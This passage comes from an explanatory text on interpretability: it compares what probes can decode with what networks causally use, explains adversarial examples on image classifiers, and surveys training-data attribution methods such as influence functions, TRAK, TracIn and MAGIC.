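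Erasure can also create activations that no real image produces. Suppose unit A is 1 when the initials are present and 0 when they are absent, but has no connection to the logit. Unit B is 0 for every real image, but feeds into the logit with a weight of 3. Because B never varies, a probe can give it any weight without losing accuracy, so the probe's direction might be (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the logit falls by 1.5. The fall comes entirely from B, so it doesn't show that the network uses the initials. Jiang describes a related result by Makelov and colleagues, who found that an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

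### Transplanting activations

Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying activations from another real input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to an image transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. They ran the transformer on an image with two objects and on the same image with the second object removed. Then they copied the activations for the remaining object's image patch from one run to the other.

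In the middle layers, copying patch activations from one image into another changed the predicted count to match the first image, although probes could read the count from those patches only poorly. A network may therefore use a patch even when a probe fails on it. In the last layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the prediction.

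The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of very simple images. Patching also doesn't completely remove the problem of unnatural activations. Each copied activation came from a real image, but the combination of activations in the altered run did not.

### A truth probe in a language model

Language models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each one. The two rankings shared only about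 12% of their top features.

They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so a general breakdown didn't cause the changes.

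Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so some advantage was to be expected. The advantage was also smaller when they selected the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Removing the features made the model answer "False" more often but didn't make it more accurate.

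*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper separation in two families of language models, where the internal pathways that encoded a concept didn't causally overlap with those that generated the output. This may not be true of every concept, because removing the shared features in Gemma affected both the probe and the answer.

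## What do adversarial examples reveal about what a network relies on?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's answer, whereas Tiwari and colleagues changed a language model's answers by removing features inside it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an image classifier give wrong answers by adding a pattern that people can hardly see, which they computed by maximising the network's error. The same pattern could also fool a second network trained on different photographs, so they concluded that it was not a random artefact of training. Both networks may have acquired the weakness from something the photographs have in common. Adversarial examples could therefore be evidence about what networks learn, as well as a security problem.

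### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a paper from the following year, blames the nearly linear way in which networks respond to small changes. Take a linear score, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If each pixel i changes by δᵢ, the score changes by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. Suppose that nobody notices a change of ε or less in any pixel. The largest increase then comes from raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε:

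δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ), which raises F by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, each pixel adds 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The chosen pattern therefore moves the score 100 times as far as random noise of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so for the knee X-ray it would be 224.

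In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε sign(∂loss/∂x)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) named this the fast gradient sign method. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. To steer the network towards a chosen class, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

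This explains how invisible changes can have a large effect. It doesn't explain why training gives weight to patterns that people don't notice.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn these patterns because they help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

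useful: E[y f(x)] > 0
robust: E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose that y f(x) averages 0.8 for one feature, and that the allowed changes can lower it by at most 0.2. The average stays at 0.6 or above, so the feature is robust. For another feature the average is 0.5, but the changes can lower it by 0.9. In the worst case the average falls to −0.4 and the feature points to the wrong class, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both lower the loss. Zech and colleagues found faint traces of the hospital across chest X-rays, and these might be non-robust features.

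To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network predicted that class, and changed the label to match. A slightly altered picture of a dog might now be labelled "frog", so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

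In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "frog", for example. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
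| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible content would call an ordinary dog a frog and score below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The new network reached 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues infer that networks use predictive patterns that people can't see.

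They also tried to remove these patterns from the data using an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to raise its loss as much as possible. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them was also accurate but had almost no resistance. Both resulting networks were trained the same way, so the vulnerability depends at least partly on the data.

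People may be able to see some of the patterns that networks respond to in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to each image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance.

### Leaks and bugs

Several researchers replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*, and one worry was that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 for that label. The attack raises the average to 0.1, and a network could learn from the difference. With the fixed rule, all the images labelled "cat" show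 dogs, and the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear model on robust features alone. When trained on the randomly relabelled images, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so leakage explains part of the result for that version. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The leakage looks larger when compared with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. When trained on the images relabelled by the fixed rule, the linear model reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh accepts that non-robust features probably account for most of the accuracy for that version.

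Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He altered each image so that it fooled one network f while ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained separately on the same task, still gave the correct class:

minimise loss(f, x′, wrong class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x′, correct class)

He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every image to the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible content of these images would assign an ordinary photograph to the class after its correct one. The last two columns of the table show how often a network trained on these images chose the correct class and how often it chose the next class.

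| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | After retraining: correct class | After retraining: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's alterations exploited quirks of a single network. They fooled that network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about the correct classes.

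Nakkiran also gave an example of how such quirks can arise. He trained a ResNet18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A simple classifier could solve this task and resist very large changes. But when the ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 (on a scale from −1 to 1) reversed its answer for almost every test image. When he stopped the training before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

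In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they did not mean to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, since the alterations that didn't transfer also taught a new network nothing. In their own tests, networks trained under the fixed rule followed the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran found the reverse for the standard attack (23.7% for the hidden patterns against 40.4% for the visible content), but networks followed the hidden patterns more (33.2% against 27.3%) in a version that limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel. Which of the two a network follows more seems to depend on the attack.

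Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs with entirely wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that his view is much the same as their own. If a model calls a horse on green grass a frog, the mistake shows that the model associates green with frogs, and a second model can learn this association from it. On both views, the first model's errors contain information about the patterns it responds to.

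If a doctor flips the knee network's answer by adding faint noise to an X-ray, the flip alone doesn't show whether the network has learned a faint but real pattern or memorised mistakes in the labels. Testing the altered X-ray on other networks trained for the same task would help. If it changes their answers too, a pattern in the data is the more likely explanation.

### Features that share directions

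A newer explanation starts from superposition, in which a layer's features have overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the overlaps. If feature i has the direction fᵢ and is active with strength aᵢ, the reading for some other feature, the target, rises by

Σᵢ aᵢ (fᵢ · f_target)

Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. On an ordinary image, only one of these features might be active, with a strength of 1, and the network ignores the resulting reading of 0.1. An attack that gives all 100 features a strength of 0.05 produces a reading of 0.5, and the network responds as if the target were present. The arithmetic is the same as for the pixels, and an attacker can repeat it at every layer.

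Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then rebuild them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks packed in more features and attacks did more damage, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Networks given adversarial training packed in fewer features. In the two networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained one.

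They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real network, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as indirect evidence of less superposition. But if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, there are fewer features to reconstruct. The training would then reduce superposition even if superposition had not caused the network's vulnerability.

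Another of their findings fits the theory more closely. In the last group of layers, an ordinary image activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. The one-step gradient sign attack raised the number only to 128, so not every attack works by activating many extra features at that depth.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from toy models and image transformers, and reports that how features are arranged helps predict which attacks transfer and which classes are most vulnerable. It claims only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and that weakness may differ between networks.

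The two accounts differ on what a flip reveals. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the alteration contains patterns that the network also uses on ordinary images. If the cause is superposition, the alteration may instead activate features that almost never occur together, and the overlaps it exploits may have no effect on ordinary predictions. Gorton and Lewis think their account can also explain the relabelling experiment, because the features activated together are useful, but they don't test this.

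### Clearer gradients, different network

A plain gradient map usually looks like static, but Ilyas and colleagues cite an observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case, with a linear classifier and normally distributed classes, which suggests that adversarial training does not produce better explanations.

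Suppose that a classifier uses two measurements of each image. They average (1, 0.2) in one class and (−1, −0.2) in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second measurement is faint but reliable, since its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, while those of the first lie only one. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives the weights

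w = (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20)

This classifier is correct 98.7% of the time. Its gradient is (1, 20), which points almost entirely along the second measurement, although the visible difference between the classes is mostly in the first. The gradient is at a 76-degree angle to the line connecting the two class averages.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the variances were larger, with the smallest variances growing by the largest factor. For one strength of attack, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14 under their formula. The gradient becomes (0.84, 1.46), and the angle shrinks to 49 degrees. The map looks more like the difference between the classes, but the classifier's accuracy falls to 90.8%.

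Robustness and a recognisable gradient are closely related here. For a linear score without a constant term, the smallest change that flips the answer for an image x has the length

|w · x| / |w| = |x| |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the image. For the average image of a class, this length is 0.25 before adversarial training and 0.67 after it. The closer the gradient is to the image, the larger the change an attacker needs.

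Both gradients are perfectly faithful, because the gradient of a linear score is its weights. The first looks odd because the first classifier depends on the faint measurement. Adversarial training produced a different classifier, and the clearer map explains only that one. If a hospital used an ordinary network to grade knees but showed doctors the maps of an adversarially trained copy, the maps could be easy to read and wrong about the network in use. Ilyas and colleagues similarly note that methods that force an explanation to look natural, such as the penalties used in feature visualisation, can hide patterns that the network relies on.

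### Attacks in a known place

Attacks can also test saliency maps. Unlike the changes described earlier, which altered the map but not the prediction, an attack changes the prediction, and a good map should show where the cause lies. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, took 112 photographs of their own and divided each into regions by colour. They altered the pixels in a single region until the classifier Inception v3 classified the photograph as a wolf spider. This gave them 608 altered images in which they knew where the change was.

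They used intersection over union to compare the altered region with the pixels each method ranked highest. All three methods did clearly better than a random choice of pixels. LIME did best, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3, followed by Guided Backpropagation (2.06) and the plain gradient (2.58).

The ranking partly reflects the shape of the altered regions. LIME scores whole superpixels, which are compact patches of similar colour, and the altered regions were also such patches, although a different program drew them. A method that highlights scattered pixels would do badly even if those pixels had the most influence. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, even though the plain gradient passed the randomisation tests more convincingly.

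Göpfert and colleagues mention another difficulty, which is that pixels outside the altered region can contribute to the new prediction. If the rest of the photograph already gave "wolf spider" a logit of 2, and the attack raised it to 6, the altered region explains the increase of 4 but not the original 2. A map that also highlights other parts of the photograph might therefore be right.

### What an attack changes inside the network

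Other researchers look for the internal features that an attack alters. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) made 42,000 adversarial images from photographs of eight classes, such as fire trucks, zebras and bananas, using three kinds of attack on five networks. They used cosine similarity to compare each layer's activations before and after the attack. The similarity fell increasingly fast in deeper layers, to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of two networks under the stronger attacks.

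They then broke down the changes in the activations into a few directions and found that only some of these were responsible for the attack's success. The directions depended mainly on the target class. An attack that makes the network classify a fire truck as a banana therefore pushes the activations in much the same direction as one that makes it classify a zebra as a banana, even if the attacks use different methods. This suggests that a consistent direction in the activations serves as evidence for bananas. But the directions come from a mathematical decomposition, and they needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a yellow curve.

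Wu, Su and colleagues, in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, use an attack to score the units that matter to a whole class. They search for the smallest single pattern δ that makes the network abandon the class for every image in a collection when they subtract it. The score of unit j is the average fall in its activation:

sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [fⱼ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xᵢ − δ)]

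They set negative scores to zero, combine the units in proportion to their scores, and test which concepts the combination can distinguish. Because the score measures only the change in activation, a unit can score highly even if later layers don't use it. Wu and colleagues also require the pattern to keep working after transformations such as added noise, to rule out patterns that affect only fragile units. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network may rely partly on those fragile units, and this method would tend to miss them.

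An attacker can also use an adversarial patch, a visible change to a small part of the image that someone could print as a sticker. If researchers restrict their search to patches that people can recognise, a successful patch may suggest a faulty association that they can describe in words. Suppose a search on the knee network produced a patch that looked like white capital letters. The doctor could then paste the hospital's real initials onto X-rays from elsewhere and count how many predictions changed to grade 4. She would need this test because the patch might work through its brightness or its edges instead of the letters.

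### A flip and the original prediction

An attack shows that a certain change is enough to flip the answer. It does not show what produced the answer in the first place. Suppose that the knee network chooses between grade 4 and grade 1 by the difference between their logits. For one X-ray, the initials contribute 1.2 to this difference, the joint contributes −0.3, and a faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels contributes nothing:

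1.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.9

The network predicts grade 4. If the pattern has the same weights as the linear score at the start of this section, an invisible change to those pixels can lower the difference by 1.0, to −0.1, which changes the answer to grade 1. The pattern contributed nothing to the original prediction, though the doctor might conclude from this change that the network had based its grade on it. The initials did contribute, since covering them would lower the difference to −0.3.

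## How is the influence of a training example estimated?

If the hospital's initials raise the knee network's score for grade 4, something in the training data caused this. The doctor's fourth question is which training X-rays were responsible. The finished network contains no record of this, so researchers have to work out how the network would have differed if it had been trained on other data.

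### Training again without one example

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one X-ray from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and compares its output for the patient in question with the original network's. With 10,000 X-rays and an hour for each training run, testing every X-ray would take more than a year. Separating the effect of the missing X-ray from chance also requires averaging over several runs, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so even two networks trained on the same data give slightly different outputs.

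Leave-one-out retraining also underestimates the influence of duplicates. Suppose the network learned its shortcut from 1,000 X-rays with the initials. Removing any one of them leaves 999, so the output hardly changes and each X-ray gets a score near zero. Covering one of two copies of the initials on an X-ray has the same problem.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids retraining by adapting a technique from statistics. The technique estimates the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight, rather than removing it.

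Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the network has weights θ. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

Here Δ is the distance the weights have moved. At the old minimum ∇R(θ̂) was zero, so after a small move it is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R with respect to the weights. Ignoring terms that are smaller still, we get HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

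Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this move by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that loss. For each unit of ε, the effect is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that a positive I means the example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the test loss. Some researchers measure the effect on the probability of the answer instead, which reverses the sign.

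The training gradient, on the right of the formula, shows how strongly the example pulls on the weights and in which direction. In logistic regression, the size of this pull is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This factor is 0.01 when the probability is 99% and 0.8 when it is 20%. Outliers and mislabelled examples can therefore have a lot of influence.

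The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move in response. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. If the average loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the weights 100 times as far in the second direction, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The test gradient then shows how much this movement affects the prediction.

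A simpler method is to look for training images that resemble the test image. Koh and Liang compared the two approaches on a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, and every image of a one appeared to harm it. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap to some extent. When they used the full formula, they found that many of the sevens were harmful.

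### The smallest case

Suppose a model consists of a single number θ and is trained on the values 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 4. There the gradient for the value 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and the Hessian is 1, so adding weight ε to the 9 moves θ at a rate of 5 per unit of ε. Removing the 9 corresponds to ε = −1/3, for which the formula predicts that θ changes by −5/3.

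The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true move is −5/2. The formula underestimates the size of the move because it uses the curvature of all three values, and removing 9 also removes a third of that curvature. Dividing −5/3 by the remaining 2/3 gives the correct −5/2. In general, when a value z is removed from n values with mean m, the formula predicts a move of −(z − m)/n, and the true move is −(z − m)/(n − 1). The prediction is two thirds of the true move for three values and 99.9% of it for 1,000.

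The error can be worse for a test loss. If the test value is 3, the loss at θ̂ = 4 is 0.5. Removing 9 moves θ past 3 to 1.5, which raises the loss to 1.125. The formula instead predicts that the loss will fall by 5/3, which is impossible because the loss would become negative.

The formula assumes that the change is small, that the loss has a single minimum, and that training has reached it. The last two assumptions hold for a mean, but both usually fail for deep networks, because many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, along which the formula predicts that the weights move infinitely far or the wrong way.

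The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and the small constant λ, called damping, adds some curvature in every direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the score then approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit one example better or worse, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs for the other examples. This effect can differ considerably from that of training from scratch on different data, which the score no longer approximates.

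### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 48 trillion for the chest X-ray network that Zech and colleagues trained. But the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. A researcher can compute this list once for each prediction and then multiply it by the gradient of every training example.

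Koh and Liang found the product by repeating a simple step, a method known as LiSSA. If v is the test gradient, the step is

r ← v + (I − H) r, starting from r = v

With a single weight, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the successive values of r are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach v/H = 2. Each step takes at least as long as computing a gradient, and a large network may need thousands of steps for each prediction.

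Grosse and colleagues replaced this procedure with EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer separately in a form that is easy to invert. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. If activations and unit gradients vary independently, the curvature matrix for the whole layer can be built from one small matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. EK-FAC keeps the directions from this approximation and remeasures the curvature along each one, which adds another million numbers. The approximation has to be computed only once for each network.

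Computing the gradients of the training examples then takes the most work. For a language model, doing this for the whole training set takes about as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues tried selecting the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer under study. But this filter would miss any passage that had influenced the answer without sharing its words, so they also searched unfiltered text, computing each passage's gradient once and using it for many questions. They compressed the gradients for the questions to fit them all into memory.

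*TRAK* (2023) shortens the gradients themselves. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which reduces a list of millions of numbers to a list of k. On average, the product of two shortened gradients is proportional to the product of the originals. With k = 1,000, the typical error is about 3% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model of these short lists φ, for which there is a cheap approximation to leave-one-out retraining:

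score of example i = φ_testᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Φ contains the short lists for all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of example i. The formula again combines a test gradient, an inverse curvature and a training gradient, but the matrix it inverts is only k by k. TRAK averages the result over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. Each of these simplifications can add error, and *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) warns that the method may miss influential examples if there are too few projected dimensions.

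The factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks the scores of training examples whose labels the network predicts confidently. If the knee network gives a tagged X-ray of a severely arthritic knee a probability of 0.99 for grade 4, the X-ray's score is multiplied by 0.01, even if it helped teach the network the shortcut. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe the same problem in language models, where the ordinary loss gives almost no gradient for a word that the model has learned to predict confidently. They remove the factor by using the gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)] instead. They also score a document by its few highest-scoring tokens, because averaging over all of them can hide the influence of the sentence that taught the model a fact.

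### Training on random subsets

Other methods avoid gradients by training many networks on random subsets of the data. For datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, a researcher records each network's output for one test example and fits a linear formula:

output ≈ c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is 1 if training example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and cᵢ is its influence score. This is much like LIME, with training examples in place of superpixels.

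Feldman and Zhang used random subsets of the training data to estimate memorisation, which is the effect of a training example on the network's prediction for that same example. If 95% of the networks trained with a certain X-ray grade it correctly, but only 15% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.80. A score this high suggests that the network can't learn to predict the label from the other X-rays, perhaps because the knee is unusual or the label is wrong.

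Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley values described earlier to training examples instead of image regions. It usually measures changes in the network's accuracy on a test set, but it can also measure changes in a single prediction.

These methods treat duplicates differently. Suppose the network learns the shortcut if its training data include at least one of two similar X-rays. Leave-one-out retraining gives each a score of 0, because the other is still present when one is removed. Data Shapley gives each ½, and so does a datamodel fitted to random halves of the data. With 1,000 similar X-rays, Data Shapley gives each 0.001, and these values add up to the whole effect. But a random half of the data will almost certainly contain some of the 1,000, so the datamodel gives each almost 0.

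The disadvantage of methods of this kind is that they typically need tens of thousands of training runs, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), although the same networks can then explain many predictions. The paper instead proposes a method for image generators that compares patches of a generated picture with patches of the training images, without using the generator. This takes little computation and works for models that a company keeps secret. But it would give the same scores for any two generators trained on the same images, even if only one of them had copied a picture.

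### Following the training run

A network's weights are the result of many small steps, so another approach is to track what each example did along the way. If a step of size η uses example z, it changes the weights by −η∇L(z). It therefore lowers the test loss by about η∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

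score = Σ_t η_t ∇L(z_test, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

This method requires neither a Hessian nor a network that has reached a minimum. However, it counts the full effect of every training step, even if later steps partly undo it.

The mean of 1, 2 and 9 illustrates the difference. Suppose θ starts at 0 and training takes two steps, each going halfway to the mean, so θ moves to 2 and then to 3. The value 9 contributes ½ × ⅓ × (9 − 0) = 1.5 to the first step and ½ × ⅓ × (9 − 2) = 1.17 to the second. If we use θ itself as the output, TracIn's score for 9 is the sum of these contributions, 2.67. The scores for 2 and 1 are 0.33 and 0. The three scores add up to 3, the total distance θ moved, just as the attributions of Integrated Gradients add up to the change from the baseline.

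But if θ had been slightly higher after the first step, the second step would have removed half of the difference, because θ would have had less distance left to move. Only half of the first contribution remains, so the final θ responds to extra weight on 9 at a rate of 0.75 + 1.17 = 1.92. Unrolled differentiation computes this rate by following the effect of the extra weight through every step. It predicts that training without 9 would lower the final θ by 1.92, but repeating the two steps without 9 lowers it by 2.17, from 3 to 0.83.

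If training continues, the rate settles at 5/3, the value the influence function gave, while TracIn's score for 9 keeps growing. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, the influence function approximates unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This may help explain why the formula is sometimes useful for networks that violate its original assumptions.

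Unrolled differentiation used to be too computationally demanding for large networks, so researchers approximated it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes it exactly. The method starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and works backwards through the training run, adding up each training example's contribution at every step. A single backward pass scores every training example for one prediction. This pass needs the network's weights at every step. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the method keeps a small set and recomputes the rest (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026).

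In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation for each prediction as training the network. For one prediction by a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on a single graphics processor with MAGIC, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's computation rises in proportion to the number of predictions, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many predictions together.

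Most methods estimate how new networks would behave on average if someone trained them on different data. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data can change the result. They can then estimate how this particular network would have turned out with different data. That is closer to what the doctor wants to know, although she would need the exact record of the training run.

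Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the variation between networks is worth studying too. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one data point changed the networks' average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between networks. A score based on averages would not show this increase.

The exact method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight only slightly changes the gradient with respect to the example weights. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out what the network learned in those steps.

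The table compares the methods. "Gradients" means that the method needs access to the network's weights.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one example | Training data and procedure | At least one training run per training example |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Effect of a small change in an example's weight, close to the finished network | Training data, gradients | One curvature fit, then one gradient per training example |
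| TRAK | Average leave-one-out effect in a linear approximation | Training data, gradients of several networks | Several training runs, then one gradient per example and network |
| TracIn | Total effect of the steps that used an example | Training data, gradients at saved checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
| Datamodels | Average effect of including an example in a random subset | Training data and procedure | Up to tens of thousands of training runs |
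| Data Shapley | Average effect of adding an example, over subsets of all sizes | Training data and procedure | Up to tens of thousands of training runs |
| MAGIC | Effect of a small change in an example's weight in one particular training run | Exact repetition of a smooth training run | Three to five training runs per prediction |

### Koh and Liang's demonstrations

Koh and Liang showed several uses for influence scores, mostly with models simple enough to satisfy the formula's assumptions. In one experiment, they reversed the "spam" or "not spam" label on a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression model on the full set. To find the wrong labels, they ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, a measure similar to Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score. A person who checked the emails in this order would find the wrong labels sooner than by checking those with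 the highest loss first or by checking at random.

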